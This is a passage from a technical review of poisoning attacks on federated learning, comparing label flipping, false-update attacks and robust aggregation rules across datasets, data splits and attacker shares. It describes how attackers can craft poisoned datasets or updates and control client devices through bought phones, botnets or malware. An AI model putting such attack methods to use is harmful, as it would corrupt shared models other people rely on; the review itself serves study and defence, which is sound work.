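On MNIST, the ranking of attacks depended most on how the data were divided among clients. The table gives attack impact in percentage points, again averaged over the defences. FedOpt here is equivalent to FedAvg with equal weights.

| Attack | FedSGD, IID | FedSGD, uneven | FedOpt, IID | FedOpt, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 2.5 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
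| Gaussian noise | 38.9 | 27.5 | 33.5 | 14.5 |
| Sign flipping | 45.4 | 51.4 | 17.1 | 34.8 |
| A Little Is Enough | 8.2 | 62.1 | 45.4 | 34.6 |
| Inner product manipulation | 29.6 | 51.6 | 27.3 | 46.4 |
| Fang and colleagues | 29.3 | 47.8 | 22.5 | 37.1 |
| Min-Max | 9.7 | 66.1 | 7.1 | 56.2 |
| Min-Sum | 9.0 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 66.9 |
| Mimic | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The damage from Min-Max and Min-Sum changed most between shuffled and uneven data. With FedSGD, Min-Sum lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on shuffled data and 67.7 on uneven data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the greater distance between honest updates, which is convincing because both attacks use that distance as their limit. In the CIFAR-10 tests with FedSGD, the two attacks also did more damage on uneven data, but only by about five points.

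Their explanation of the simple attacks fits the results less well. They argue that Gaussian noise and sign flipping both work better on IID data because a disturbance then affects all clients alike. The results support this for noise on MNIST, but sign flipping did more damage on uneven data under both algorithms, as the earlier quadratic example predicts for clients whose best models differ.

Noise could do less harm on uneven data because honest updates from clients with different data are already scattered, so adding noise of a fixed size may change their average relatively little. This explanation is untested, and the difference nearly disappears on CIFAR-10, where noise lowered accuracy with FedSGD by 22.6 points on shuffled data and 20.2 on uneven data.

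Uneven data help Mimic in theory, but they cannot explain why it did better on CIFAR-10, although Zhang and colleagues also suggest that they do. Under FedSGD, Mimic lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.2 points with IID data and 6.5 points with uneven data. Under FedOpt, the attacked model was more accurate with uneven data (69.7%) than with IID data (68.2%).

### FedSGD and several local steps

Zhang and colleagues conclude that every model-poisoning attack does more damage under FedSGD than under FedOpt. Averaged over the two data splits, this holds for all eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and for seven on MNIST. The exception is A Little Is Enough, which lowered MNIST accuracy by an average of 35 points with FedSGD and 40 with FedOpt. Sign flipping lowered accuracy by 48 points with FedSGD but only 26 with FedOpt.

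They suggest that small deviations have more chances to accumulate under FedSGD because the server combines updates more often relative to the amount of local training. They also suggest that several local steps make each honest update steadier, so false ones are easier to recognise.

The amount of training is a third possible explanation. FedSGD ran for 500 rounds on MNIST and 800 on CIFAR-10, while FedOpt ran for 500 rounds with five times as much local training per round. On unevenly divided CIFAR-10, the FedSGD model reached only 63.0% without an attack, compared with about 72% for FedOpt. It probably needed more training, so attacks that only slow training would have lowered its accuracy more. This can't be the whole explanation, because both algorithms exceeded 96% on evenly shuffled MNIST without an attack, yet sign flipping lowered accuracy by 45.4 points with one and 17.1 with the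 other.

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) found the same difference in *Decoding FL Defenses* when they ran a directed attack against the trimmed mean. The attack lowered accuracy more with FedSGD than with FedAvg, which they attribute to FedSGD's slow convergence because it gives attackers more rounds in which to act. The same defence may therefore look weaker when tested with FedSGD than with FedAvg.

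Label flipping shows no such pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that most data-poisoning attacks are stronger under FedOpt, because local training gives false examples more time to take effect. But they measure strength by adding the attack's success rate to the share of accuracy the model keeps, so an attack scores higher if it does less general damage. This measure suits backdoors but is wrong for attacks on accuracy. Even the success rate alone was slightly higher for label flipping under FedSGD than under FedOpt, at 30% compared with 23% on MNIST and 10% compared with 8% on CIFAR-10.

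### Attacks early, late or throughout

Final accuracy also depends on when the attackers were active. In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) trained several kinds of model on MNIST for ten rounds, with a quarter of the clients dishonest. The attacks ran in every round, in three middle rounds, or in the last three. The server used plain averaging for the six models in the table below.

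Their label-flipping clients added one to some labels, the same scheme that Shrestha and Joshi used. Their model-poisoning clients began with a randomly initialised model. In each round of the attack, they sent an enlarged version of the difference between that model and the current shared model. This update resembles FedSecurity's random mode, r − w, multiplied by a factor greater than one.

The table shows final accuracy in percent. The recurrent network and the LSTM (a recurrent network with a longer memory) process each image as a sequence of rows.

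| Model | No attack | Labels, every round | Labels, middle | Labels, end | Updates, every round | Updates, middle | Updates, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.8 | 61.9 | 85.3 | 74.5 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| Support vector classifier | 90.0 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 87.1 | 43.6 | 90.0 | 45.8 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 94.6 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 91.6 | 71.3 | 83.9 | 70.6 |
| Convolutional network | 94.5 | 88.1 | 93.9 | 75.6 | 9.8 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
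| Recurrent network | 92.0 | 91.6 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 14.2 | 17.8 | 11.1 |
| LSTM | 97.2 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 96.6 | 14.3 | 8.9 | 15.3 |

False updates reduced the accuracy of the convolutional network, the recurrent network and the LSTM to roughly the level of guessing, no matter when the attack took place. Flipped labels lowered the LSTM's accuracy by less than one point. The convolutional network's 9.8% accuracy under the longest attack again matches that of a model that labels every picture 0, and its precision score is consistent with this explanation.

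Models usually recovered from flipped labels if the attack stopped after the middle rounds. All six finished within two points of their normal accuracy, consistent with what Tolpegin and colleagues found in 2020. The three networks that collapsed under false updates did not recover, although they had at least three honest rounds left. The attack may have pushed their parameters too far for honest gradients to repair, or they may have needed more time.

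The support vector classifier had the same accuracy, to four decimal places, after a middle-round attack as without one, and its loss was identical. This is probably because each client fitted a new classifier in every round and ignored the model it had received. If so, the result doesn't show that this kind of model recovers especially well from attacks.

Label flipping harmed some models. When attacks ran in every round, logistic regression lost 24.9 points of accuracy to label flipping and 21.8 to false updates, so the more damaging attack isn't the same for every model. The convolutional network lost 19 points when label flipping ran only at the end, but about six when it ran throughout. There is no obvious reason for a longer attack to do less harm, so chance may have played a part.

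Mapakshi and colleagues did not test the two attacks at equal strength either, since they enlarged the false update, which gave it an advantage over the flipped labels. They also tried a second form of data poisoning, in which clients generated pictures of digits missing from their own data and gave them false labels. This attack lowered the accuracy of each of the four neural networks by less than four percentage points.

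With a detector for dishonest clients, accuracy under false updates rose to about 80% in the worst cases. These results need caution because, for five of the six models, accuracy with the detector was almost exactly 86% of its normal value when the attack ran throughout training, 98% when it ran in the middle and 88% at the end. Five different models are very unlikely to produce the same three ratios in separate training runs, and the results without the detector don't show this pattern.

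### What most defence papers test

Many papers that propose defences don't test them under the conditions that changed the rankings above. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 such papers and found that about half used IID data, about 40% used FedSGD and about 30% used MNIST. According to their abstract, that 30% used only MNIST, but the detailed survey doesn't make this clear. Khan and colleagues consider MNIST intrinsically robust because a model can learn it well enough to withstand some attacks without help from the defence.

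About 40% of the papers used simple attacks, such as Gaussian noise, label flipping and sign flipping. Khan and colleagues call these attacks naive and cite earlier studies in which they performed poorly. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, however, noise and sign flipping were among the most damaging attacks on average. Both findings can be right, because the benchmark's average includes many rules that let large updates through, while researchers proposing a new defence usually test a rule designed to stop such updates. Passing that test is weak evidence that the rule would withstand a small bias hidden among honest updates.

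Only 4% of the papers measured how well the model worked for individual clients. Khan and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for each client and each class as well as overall. This could considerably change the results for label flipping, because overall accuracy largely hides a model's failure on a single class.

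## Can poisoned labels do as much harm as poisoned updates?

In the tests above, label flipping usually lowered accuracy less than false updates did, but two theoretical results differ on whether an operator can rely on that. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that in one kind of federated learning, a client can do as much harm with poisoned data as with false updates. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that false labels have such a limited effect that plain averaging can cope with them better than robust rules. Both results can be right because they assume attackers with different powers.

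### Turning a false update into data

The 2022 theorem is about personalised federated learning, in which every client keeps a model of its own and the server keeps a shared one. Write w for the shared model and mᵢ for client i's personal model. Training minimises

sum over all clients of (Lᵢ(mᵢ) + k|w − mᵢ|²)

where Lᵢ is the client's error summed over its own examples, and k sets how strongly the personal and shared models pull on each other. A very large k forces all the models to be the same, which gives ordinary federated learning. In each round, the client fits mᵢ to its data and sends the server 2k(w − mᵢ), the gradient of the second term with respect to w. The server adds up these gradients and takes a step in the opposite direction. Training settles when w is the average of the personal models.

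The theorem compares a client that writes its own gradients with one that only chooses its dataset. For any target model, if false gradients can bring the shared model to the target, then some dataset can bring it as close to the target as the attacker likes, and vice versa. The proof needs several conditions:

- The clients' error functions are convex, and the learning rate is constant.
- The false gradients converge, meaning that they settle on a fixed value.
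- An honest client that supplies enough data gets, with high probability, a personal model as close as it likes to the one that its data describe, whatever the other clients submit. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning, after "probably approximately correct".

The third condition benefits honest clients. But the server can't tell who is honest, so a system that learns whatever a client's data describe will do the same for a dishonest client.

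The construction has three steps. First, the attacker finds the value g at which its false gradients settle once the shared model has reached the target t. Next, it looks for a personal model m that would produce the same gradient honestly. This requires 2k(t − m) = g, so

m = t − g/(2k)

Finally, the attacker labels many inputs as m would label them. Honest training on this dataset recovers a model close to m, and the shared model ends up close to t.

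Suppose each model is a single number and the shared model is the average of the clients' personal models. Ten honest clients have so much data that their personal models stay at 0, and one attacker wants the shared model to be 1. The attacker then needs data that will train its own personal model to 11. With 100 honest clients, it would need 101. This resembles Blanchard and colleagues' proof that one client can choose the average, except that here the client has to produce the extreme value by training on data.

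The abstract's claim that every gradient attack can be reduced to data poisoning is broader than the theorem. A random attack with fresh noise in every round never converges, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't generally cover neural networks, because swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its predictions, so the parameters can't be uniquely recovered from the data. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove the third condition for linear and logistic regression, and suggest applying the result to the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed.

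### How much data the attacker needs

The attacker may choose its inputs, its labels and, most importantly, its number of examples. Once a client has fitted its personal model, the two forces on that model balance, so the gradient it sends to the server equals the sum of the gradients from its own examples, ignoring a small penalty on large parameters. Each false label can add only a limited amount to that sum, but a client with twice as many examples can send a gradient up to twice as long. With no limit on the number of examples, there is no limit on the gradient's length, even if every input is ordinary and only the labels are false.

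An attacker who can invent inputs needs fewer examples. In linear regression, one example is enough to move the shared model anywhere, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of clients, N, and its label in proportion to N². Farhadkhani and colleagues note that basic outlier detection could flag such an example. The attacker could instead use about N² examples with inputs of ordinary size.

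In 2022 experiments, one dishonest client joined ten honest ones, each with 6,000 MNIST images, to train a linear classifier. The dishonest client wanted the shared model to get every digit wrong by reading each 0 as a 1, each 1 as a 2 and so on. It achieved this first by sending fabricated gradients, and then by using 2,000 poisoned examples, equal to only 3.3% of the honest clients' combined data.

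That figure makes the attack look easier than it would be in practice. The attackers computed images that lay near the boundaries between digits, and some of the pixel values were impossible in a real image. When the researchers kept the pixels within the valid range, the attack took about 100,000 examples against two honest clients instead of ten. Each poisoned image also came with a probability for each of the ten digits. An ordinary dataset gives each image one label, so attackers would have to repeat each image many times with different labels to convey the same information.

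The researchers also started training near the poisoned model they expected it to reach. Because the problem has only one minimum, this is a fair check of where training ends, but it doesn't show how long an ordinary run would take to get there. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the dishonest client attacked only the last layer of a trained network. It supplied the numbers that the earlier layers would have computed, without producing images that would lead to them. Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that this is not quite data poisoning.

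A small change to the training objective stopped the gradient attack on MNIST. Using the penalty k|w − mᵢ| instead of k|w − mᵢ|² limits the length of each client's gradient to k, however far its personal model is from w, much as norm clipping does.

No defence can remove the problem entirely. Farhadkhani and colleagues use their theorem to show that an older result about false updates also applies to poisoned data. If F of N clients are dishonest, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the shared model and the average of the honest clients' preferred models will be less than F/(N − F) times the largest disagreement between two honest clients. With two dishonest clients in ten, this limit is a quarter of the largest disagreement. If half or more are dishonest, no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the distance.

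### What false labels can do to an average gradient

Peng and colleagues give the attacker much less freedom. The attacker may falsify any share of a poisoned client's labels, but the client's inputs are real, it has as many examples as every other client, and its software runs correctly. In each round, the client sends either an average gradient computed at the shared model or a running average of such gradients (momentum).

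The analysis depends on two distances. The first, ξ, is the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient, so it measures how much the honest clients differ. The second, A, is the largest distance between any poisoned client's gradient and that same average. The main assumption is that A is finite.

Peng and colleagues prove this for softmax regression, the version of logistic regression for several classes. For one example, the part of the gradient that belongs to class j is the input multiplied by the error in the model's probability for that class, which lies between −1 and 1 whatever the label. If the inputs are never negative, as with pixel brightness, averaging over a client's examples gives a class-j part no longer than the client's average image. With K classes the whole gradient is then at most √K times as long as that average image, and two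 such gradients differ by at most twice this amount. So

A ≤ 2√K × (length of the longest average image among the clients)

With ten classes, 2√K is about 6.3. The limit holds even if every label is false. Adding more examples does not raise it, because the client sends an average rather than a sum. There is no such proof for neural networks, but A also stayed bounded when Peng and colleagues measured it during their training in 2024.

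### Plain averaging against robust rules

Let δ be the share of dishonest clients. Plain averaging gives the poisoned gradients a total weight of δ, so its result can differ from the average honest gradient by at most δA. For robust rules, the difference is guaranteed to be at most ρξ, where ρ depends on the rule and on δ.

The conference version, by Peng, Li and Ling, turns these two distances into bounds for gradient descent. After enough rounds, the squared length of the honest gradient at the final model is at most

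plain averaging: 10δ²A²

robust rule: 10ρ²ξ²

A result of zero would mean that the honest clients' data offer no further direction for improvement. The bound for averaging is lower if A/ξ is less than ρ/δ. No robust rule can have a ρ below the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. With one dishonest client in ten, ρ is at least 0.125, so averaging has the better guarantee whenever A is less than 1.25 times ξ. With three in ten, this limit on A rises to 2.5 times ξ.

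Existing rules have much weaker guarantees than this. For the trimmed mean with nine honest clients and one dishonest one, Peng and colleagues prove a ρ of 1.125, so averaging has the better guarantee until A exceeds 11 times ξ.

The ratio of A to ξ depends on how much the clients differ. If every class belongs to a single client, the proofs for nine honest clients and ten classes show that ξ is at least 0.8 times the length of the longest average image, and A is at most 6.3 times that length. A could then be up to eight times ξ. At that ratio, averaging would not beat the best conceivable rule, but it would still have a better guarantee than the trimmed mean. In the 2024 experiments with this division of data, the measured values of A and ξ were close.

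These comparisons are between upper limits, and a rule with a weak guarantee can still do well in practice. The stronger argument for averaging is that the server often cannot tell an unusual client from a dishonest one. Suppose three of ten clients are dishonest, and for some parameter seven clients send 0 and three send 1. The server cannot tell from these numbers which three are lying. If the clients that sent 1 are lying, the honest average is 0. If they are honest but have unusual data, and three of the clients that sent 0 are lying, the honest average is 3/7, or about 0.43.

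The median returns 0, which is right in the first case and wrong by 0.43 in the second. Plain averaging returns 0.3, which is wrong by 0.3 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. Its worst error is smaller because the minority's values always affect the average. However, this advantage holds only because a dishonest client can't send anything more extreme than 1. If one sent 1,000, the average would be about 100 and the median would still be 0.

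Peng and colleagues use two indistinguishable cases like these to prove that no algorithm that ignores the clients' identities can guarantee a squared gradient below δ²/8 times the smaller of A² and ξ². Averaging has a bound of the same form when A is at most a constant multiple of ξ, which is what they mean by calling it order-optimal. Even when A equals ξ, the constants in the two bounds, 10 and 1/8, differ by a factor of 80, so the proof does not exclude a much better rule.

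Ignoring a minority of clients does particular harm when only they can teach the model something. Suppose ten honest clients each hold images of a different digit, and one pixel has brightness 1 in every 7 and 0 in every other digit. Before training, the model gives each digit a probability of 0.1. The client with the 7s sends an update of +0.9 for the parameter that connects this pixel to the answer "7", and the other nine send 0 because the pixel is dark in their images. Plain averaging raises the parameter by 0.09. The median and the trimmed mean return 0 in every round, so the model never learns the connection, even without an attack.

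### What happened in the experiments

In their 2024 experiments, Peng and colleagues used ten clients, one of them poisoned. The poisoned client either reversed its labels or replaced them with those to which the current shared model assigned the lowest probability. When each client held one class, averaging was the most accurate aggregation rule for softmax regression and a small neural network on MNIST, and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Averaging was usually still the most accurate when two or three clients were poisoned.

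In this setting, every rule gave lower accuracy than an unattacked model. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the poisoned client held every example of its class, so identifying and excluding that client would have left the server with no correctly labelled examples of the class.

The most detailed results are for the small network on MNIST. The clients' mixes of digits come from a Dirichlet distribution with a setting β, where a smaller β makes the mixes more uneven. The table gives accuracy in percent when the poisoned client reversed none or all of its labels. FABA repeatedly removes the update furthest from the average. LFighter sorts the gradients into two groups and discards the smaller, denser one, on the assumption that it came from the poisoned clients.

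| Division of data | Labels reversed | Plain averaging | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even (β = 5) | None | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Nearly even (β = 5) | All | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| Uneven (β = 0.1) | None | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| Uneven (β = 0.1) | All | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| Very uneven (β = 0.01) | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
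| Very uneven (β = 0.01) | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

With very uneven data, averaging had the highest final accuracy, even though the attack lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points, compared with 7.5 for the trimmed mean and 5.2 for LFighter. Averaging still ended ahead because the robust rules had already lost between 3 and 14 points before anyone falsified a label. The paper's title is therefore true of final accuracy in this setting, but not of the accuracy lost to the attack.

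In the middle rows, the attack lowered averaging's accuracy by almost 11 points, about as much as losing one digit would, while FABA and LFighter were slightly more accurate with the attack than without it. The likely reason is that FABA and LFighter always exclude at least one client, so without an attack they exclude honest clients whose data the model needs, and with one they exclude the poisoned client instead.

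Accuracy also depended on the share of false labels. At β = 0.1, averaging reached 92.8% when the poisoned client reversed 80% of its labels, but only 83.3% when it reversed all of them. The majority argument for label flipping would explain this drop if honest clients held a substantial minority of the examples of the lost digit.

Peng and colleagues tested six values of β with six shares of reversed labels. Averaging was the most accurate rule in all six combinations without false labels and in 15 of the 30 with them. Some of the margins are below 0.1 points, so these counts are only a rough guide, but they hardly support averaging in general.

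### Why the two results do not contradict each other

| Assumption | Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022 | Peng and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The attacker may invent them | Real |
| Number of examples | Unlimited | Equal for all clients |
| What a client sends | Its pull towards its own fitted model | An average gradient at the shared model |
| Limit on a false update | None under the squared penalty | At most A from the honest average |
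| Models covered by proof | Linear and logistic regression | Softmax regression for the limit A |

Whether a client's gradient grows with its number of examples is probably a more important difference than whether the attacker controls the inputs. In the 2022 proof for classification, the gradient does grow, so an attacker with enough examples can use ordinary inputs and falsify only the labels. In Peng and colleagues' setting, the client sends an average gradient, which would stay the same if it copied its dataset ten times.

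Many real systems fall somewhere in between. If the server weights clients by dataset size, as McMahan and colleagues proposed, a dishonest client can gain weight by adding examples. If nine honest clients have 6,000 examples each and a tenth client claims 54,000, the tenth has half the total weight. The distance A is still bounded, but δ is effectively 0.5 instead of 0.1. FedAvg also loosens the limit, because the bound applies to one gradient and a client can add up many local steps before it reports.

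The conference version by Peng and colleagues cites the 2022 theorem as evidence that label poisoning is essentially equivalent to model poisoning. The longer version omits this claim from its review of earlier work. The omission seems right, because the equivalence requires attackers to have more freedom over the data than Peng and colleagues give theirs.

### The case for robust rules

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, ask whether protection against arbitrary updates is excessive when only the data can be false. They conclude that it is not. In their analysis, f of n clients may have entirely false datasets, inputs included. They prove that any algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind can then be left with an excess error of order

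(f/n) × ζ²/μ

where ζ² is the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean, and μ measures how steeply the error rises away from its minimum. They also prove that the trimmed mean with worker momentum gets down to the same order of error when the f clients can send anything at all. In the worst case, an operator who guards against false updates therefore gives up no more than a constant factor against poisoned data. The matching rates of learning require a well-behaved error function, with no great difference between its steepest and flattest directions.

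This fits Peng and colleagues' lower limit better than it first appears, because the two papers measure differences between clients differently. Suppose a share δ of the honest clients is unusual and the rest are alike. If the average squared distance from the mean is ζ², the unusual clients lie about ζ/√δ from the mean, so ξ² is about ζ²/δ. Then δ²ξ² is δζ², which matches the 2024 formula apart from μ. Both papers describe the error that comes from not knowing whether an unusual client is honest. They differ over whether plain averaging can keep the error to that level, which it can only if A is bounded. Peng and colleagues object that the 2024 result is for attackers who can cause unbounded disturbances.

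Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider poison spread evenly over all the clients. If b of every client's m examples are false, this adds an error of order (b/m) × σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of the gradients between examples within a client. False data that fill a tenth of the clients therefore add an error of about 0.1ζ²/μ, while the same amount spread evenly adds about 0.1σ²/μ. They conclude that concentrated poison is more harmful when clients' data are heterogeneous, but this follows from their formula only when ζ² is larger than σ², which is not true of every heterogeneous dataset.

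### If the operator knows only that labels may be false

Plain averaging is safer against false labels than its reputation suggests, as long as clients run the software correctly, use real inputs and cannot gain weight by adding examples. The damage is then bounded, but it can still be large, as Shrestha and Joshi found when a fifth of the clients shifted all their labels.

The best rule then depends on how much honest clients' data differ. If their data are similar, filters such as FABA and LFighter do little harm and may help. If each client holds classes that no other client has, the filters can do more harm than the false labels. Between these extremes, either kind of rule can be 11 points more accurate than the other, and knowing that some labels are false isn't enough to choose between them. An operator with a small clean test set could train with both kinds of rule and compare accuracy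 for each class.

The operator usually can't confirm that a client ran the right software, so it can't be sure that false labels are the only threat. Norm clipping is a reasonable compromise here because it limits the size of every update, so the operator doesn't have to assume a limit. It also keeps unusual honest clients in the average, though it shortens any long updates they send. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, norm clipping did better than plain averaging under model poisoning on both datasets.

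## How much accuracy is lost when very few participants are dishonest?

Most of the experiments described so far made between 10% and 50% of the clients dishonest. On a phone keyboard such as Gboard, which has about a billion installations, 25% would be about 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody could realistically control so many. For systems of this kind, they proposed limits of about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, and tested how much attacks at those levels would reduce accuracy.

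Their paper came out in 2022, but many researchers still test larger shares of dishonest clients. *FIDELIS* (2025), which proposes a blockchain-based defence, tests shares of 5% to 45% in groups of 50 to 150 clients. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tests 5% to 20%, usually in groups of 50.

### What it costs to control a client

To send false updates, an attacker has to take over the training software on many phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues list three ways to do this: buying phones for about $25 each and disabling their built-in protections, renting access to a botnet (a network of hacked devices), or building a botnet by hijacking a popular app. The attacker then has to evade antivirus software and Android's integrity checks, and may need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Anyone with that much access to people's phones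 could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. Corrupting the data on a phone requires less access, which is why the limit for data poisoning is ten times higher.

This is persuasive for the largest systems, but the researchers took the limits from surveys and discussions among specialists, including a workshop at Google, rather than from measurements. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they probably knew such systems well, but their employer also had an interest in the answer.

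A percentage is also an awkward way to express this limit, because the limit comes from the cost of each device, so the realistic share should be higher in smaller systems. At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, before paying any engineers. In a system with 10,000 phones, 0.01% is a single phone, and $2,500 would buy 1%.

Fake clients could be cheaper still. Mouri and colleagues describe two earlier attacks, MPAF and PoisonedFL, in which the attacker runs programs that imitate phones instead of hacking real ones. These programs would have to pass any check that a client is a real device. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that such checks work, and argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning. They cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. A fake account is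 easier to create than a convincing fake phone, but the figure suggests that there would be many attempts to get past the checks.

Mouri and colleagues suggest malware as another route. It could spread through infected apps or software updates and act independently on each phone, so the attacker wouldn't have to coordinate the phones during training. They cite two real malware campaigns, Triada and Joker, as evidence that such infection is possible, but their Gboard attack scenario is hypothetical.

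An insider at the company behind an app might well control more than 10% of its clients. But Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such a person would probably control the server too, and so would not need to send it false updates.

### How often the server selects a dishonest client

In phone-based training, a dishonest client can do nothing in a round unless the server selects it. If a share m of a very large population is dishonest and the server selects n clients at random, the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is

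1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

| Dishonest share | 50 clients per round | 5,000 clients per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 39.5% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If 0.01% of clients are dishonest and the server selects 50 per round, one round in 200 includes a dishonest client on average. Training can last 1,000 rounds or more. In 1,000 rounds, about five would include a dishonest client, and the chance that none would is below 1%.

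Selecting more clients makes it more likely that one of them is dishonest, but also reduces the weight of each update. These effects cancel, so the dishonest clients' average weight over many rounds is m, the fraction of all clients that are dishonest, whatever the size of the rounds. If something limits the length of an update, as the training program does for flipped labels, larger rounds should make little difference. If nothing limits it, a client can make up for a weight of 1/5,000 by sending a longer update, and larger rounds give it more opportunities to do so. This matches 2021 tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues with 1% dishonest clients, in which the number of clients per round had no noticeable effect except on model poisoning under plain averaging, which did more damage in larger rounds.

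Random selection also makes it difficult to attack several rounds in a row, as some published attacks require. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate that an attack lasting five rounds has only a 0.001% chance if the server selects 10% of its clients each round. That figure is correct for one particular client, but an attacker who controls several clients needs only one of them to be selected each round. With ten dishonest clients among 100 and ten selected, the chance that at least one dishonest client is selected is about 67% per round and 13% for five rounds in a row.

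### Results on three datasets

The 2021 experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues used many more clients than most earlier studies. They split the handwritten characters of FEMNIST among 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 among 1,000, and Purchase, a set of shopping records, among 5,000. The server selected 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the other two.

The data poisoning attack reversed the labels or used the least likely ones, whichever worked better, and gave each dishonest client a greatly enlarged dataset. On FEMNIST, a dishonest client had 20,000 mislabelled examples, while an honest client had about 20 examples. Training on more mislabelled examples produced a longer update and a larger error on correctly labelled data.

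For model poisoning, they designed an attack called projected gradient ascent. A dishonest client trains the shared model to raise its error instead of lowering it, then adjusts the length of the resulting update to suit the server's aggregation rule. Plain averaging doesn't limit the length, so there they made the update enormous.

The paper's introduction gives these accuracies under plain averaging, with the attack impact in brackets:

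| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% (2.0) | 73.4% (10.0) |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% (1.5) | 82.9% (3.7) |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% (0.1) | 76.4% (9.0) |

On these figures, false updates lowered accuracy more than flipped labels did on every dataset, although only a tenth as many clients sent them. But the paper's results section reports the opposite order for FEMNIST, where accuracy started at 82.3% and fell by about 5 points with flipped labels and 2 points with false updates.

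Another passage supports the smaller figure for data poisoning, describing the effect on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 as negligible even when 1% of clients are dishonest and each has 1,000 times as much data as an honest client. The dataset of 20,000 examples was exactly that size, so a loss of 5 points with 0.1% dishonest clients would be odd. No similar passage shows which figure is right for model poisoning. The accuracy reported on Purchase without an attack is also inconsistent, at 85.4% in the introduction and 81.2% in the description of the setup. The paper therefore shows that flipped labels lower accuracy by at most about 5 points at the proposed limit, but it is poor evidence for which attack lowers accuracy more.

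Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice. But they also say that a fall in FEMNIST accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% is significant for a commercial service, because a competitor could benefit from it. By that standard, a loss of 9 or 10 points caused by one dishonest client in 10,000 would be serious.

### The collapse that the measure leaves out

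Shejwalkar and colleagues score each model in these experiments by its best round, which leaves out most of the damage from model poisoning under plain averaging. They report that the model stops learning as soon as the server selects a single dishonest client. With 0.01% dishonest clients and 50 clients selected per round, the server should first select a dishonest one after about 200 rounds on average. The highest accuracy then mostly reflects how far training had got before the first false update arrived. On CIFAR-10, for example, a model with a recorded loss of 3.7 points could have reached 82.9% accuracy and still been useless by the end of training.

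The measure has some meaning, because an operator who saved the model after every round and had clean test data could go back to the best version. But the next dishonest client would ruin that version too, unless the operator excluded such clients or limited their updates.

The same point explains why these results don't conflict with Blanchard and colleagues' proof that a single client can choose the result of plain averaging. The proof still applies to any round in which the server selects the dishonest client. Shejwalkar and colleagues say their results contradict earlier claims that averaging cannot converge with even one dishonest client, but high accuracy in the best round doesn't show that training converged.

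The number of dishonest clients is also unclear. A share of 0.01% is between three and four of FEMNIST's 34,000 clients, but only half a client on Purchase and a tenth of one on CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers simulated these fractions. If they rounded up to one client on CIFAR-10, the true share was 0.1%, and the server would have selected that client about once every 40 rounds. If they instead made each selected client dishonest with a probability of 0.01%, an attack would have occurred about once every 400 rounds, and about 8% of training runs would have had none. On CIFAR-10, the model-poisoning losses could therefore come from attacks ten times as frequent as the stated share implies, and on Purchase, from attacks twice as frequent.

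### Limiting the length of updates and the size of datasets

When so few clients are dishonest, the server has little need to identify them if it uses norm clipping, which limits the effect of any one update by capping its length. Suppose 0.1% of clients reverse their updates, every honest update has length 1 and points the same way, and the server shortens any longer update to length 1. Over 1,000 rounds of 50 clients each, about 50 of the 50,000 updates are false, so the model moves about as far as it would in 998 rounds without an attack.

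In the 2021 tests, all the attacks at the proposed limits lowered accuracy by at most 1 point under norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. With 1% dishonest clients, the loss was still below 1 point in most settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest model-poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients dishonest, to see whether damage would build up. Accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, but it fell by a little under 5 points under norm clipping. One possible reason is that honest updates shrink as the model improves, so false updates become longer relative to honest ones if the clipping threshold stays the same.

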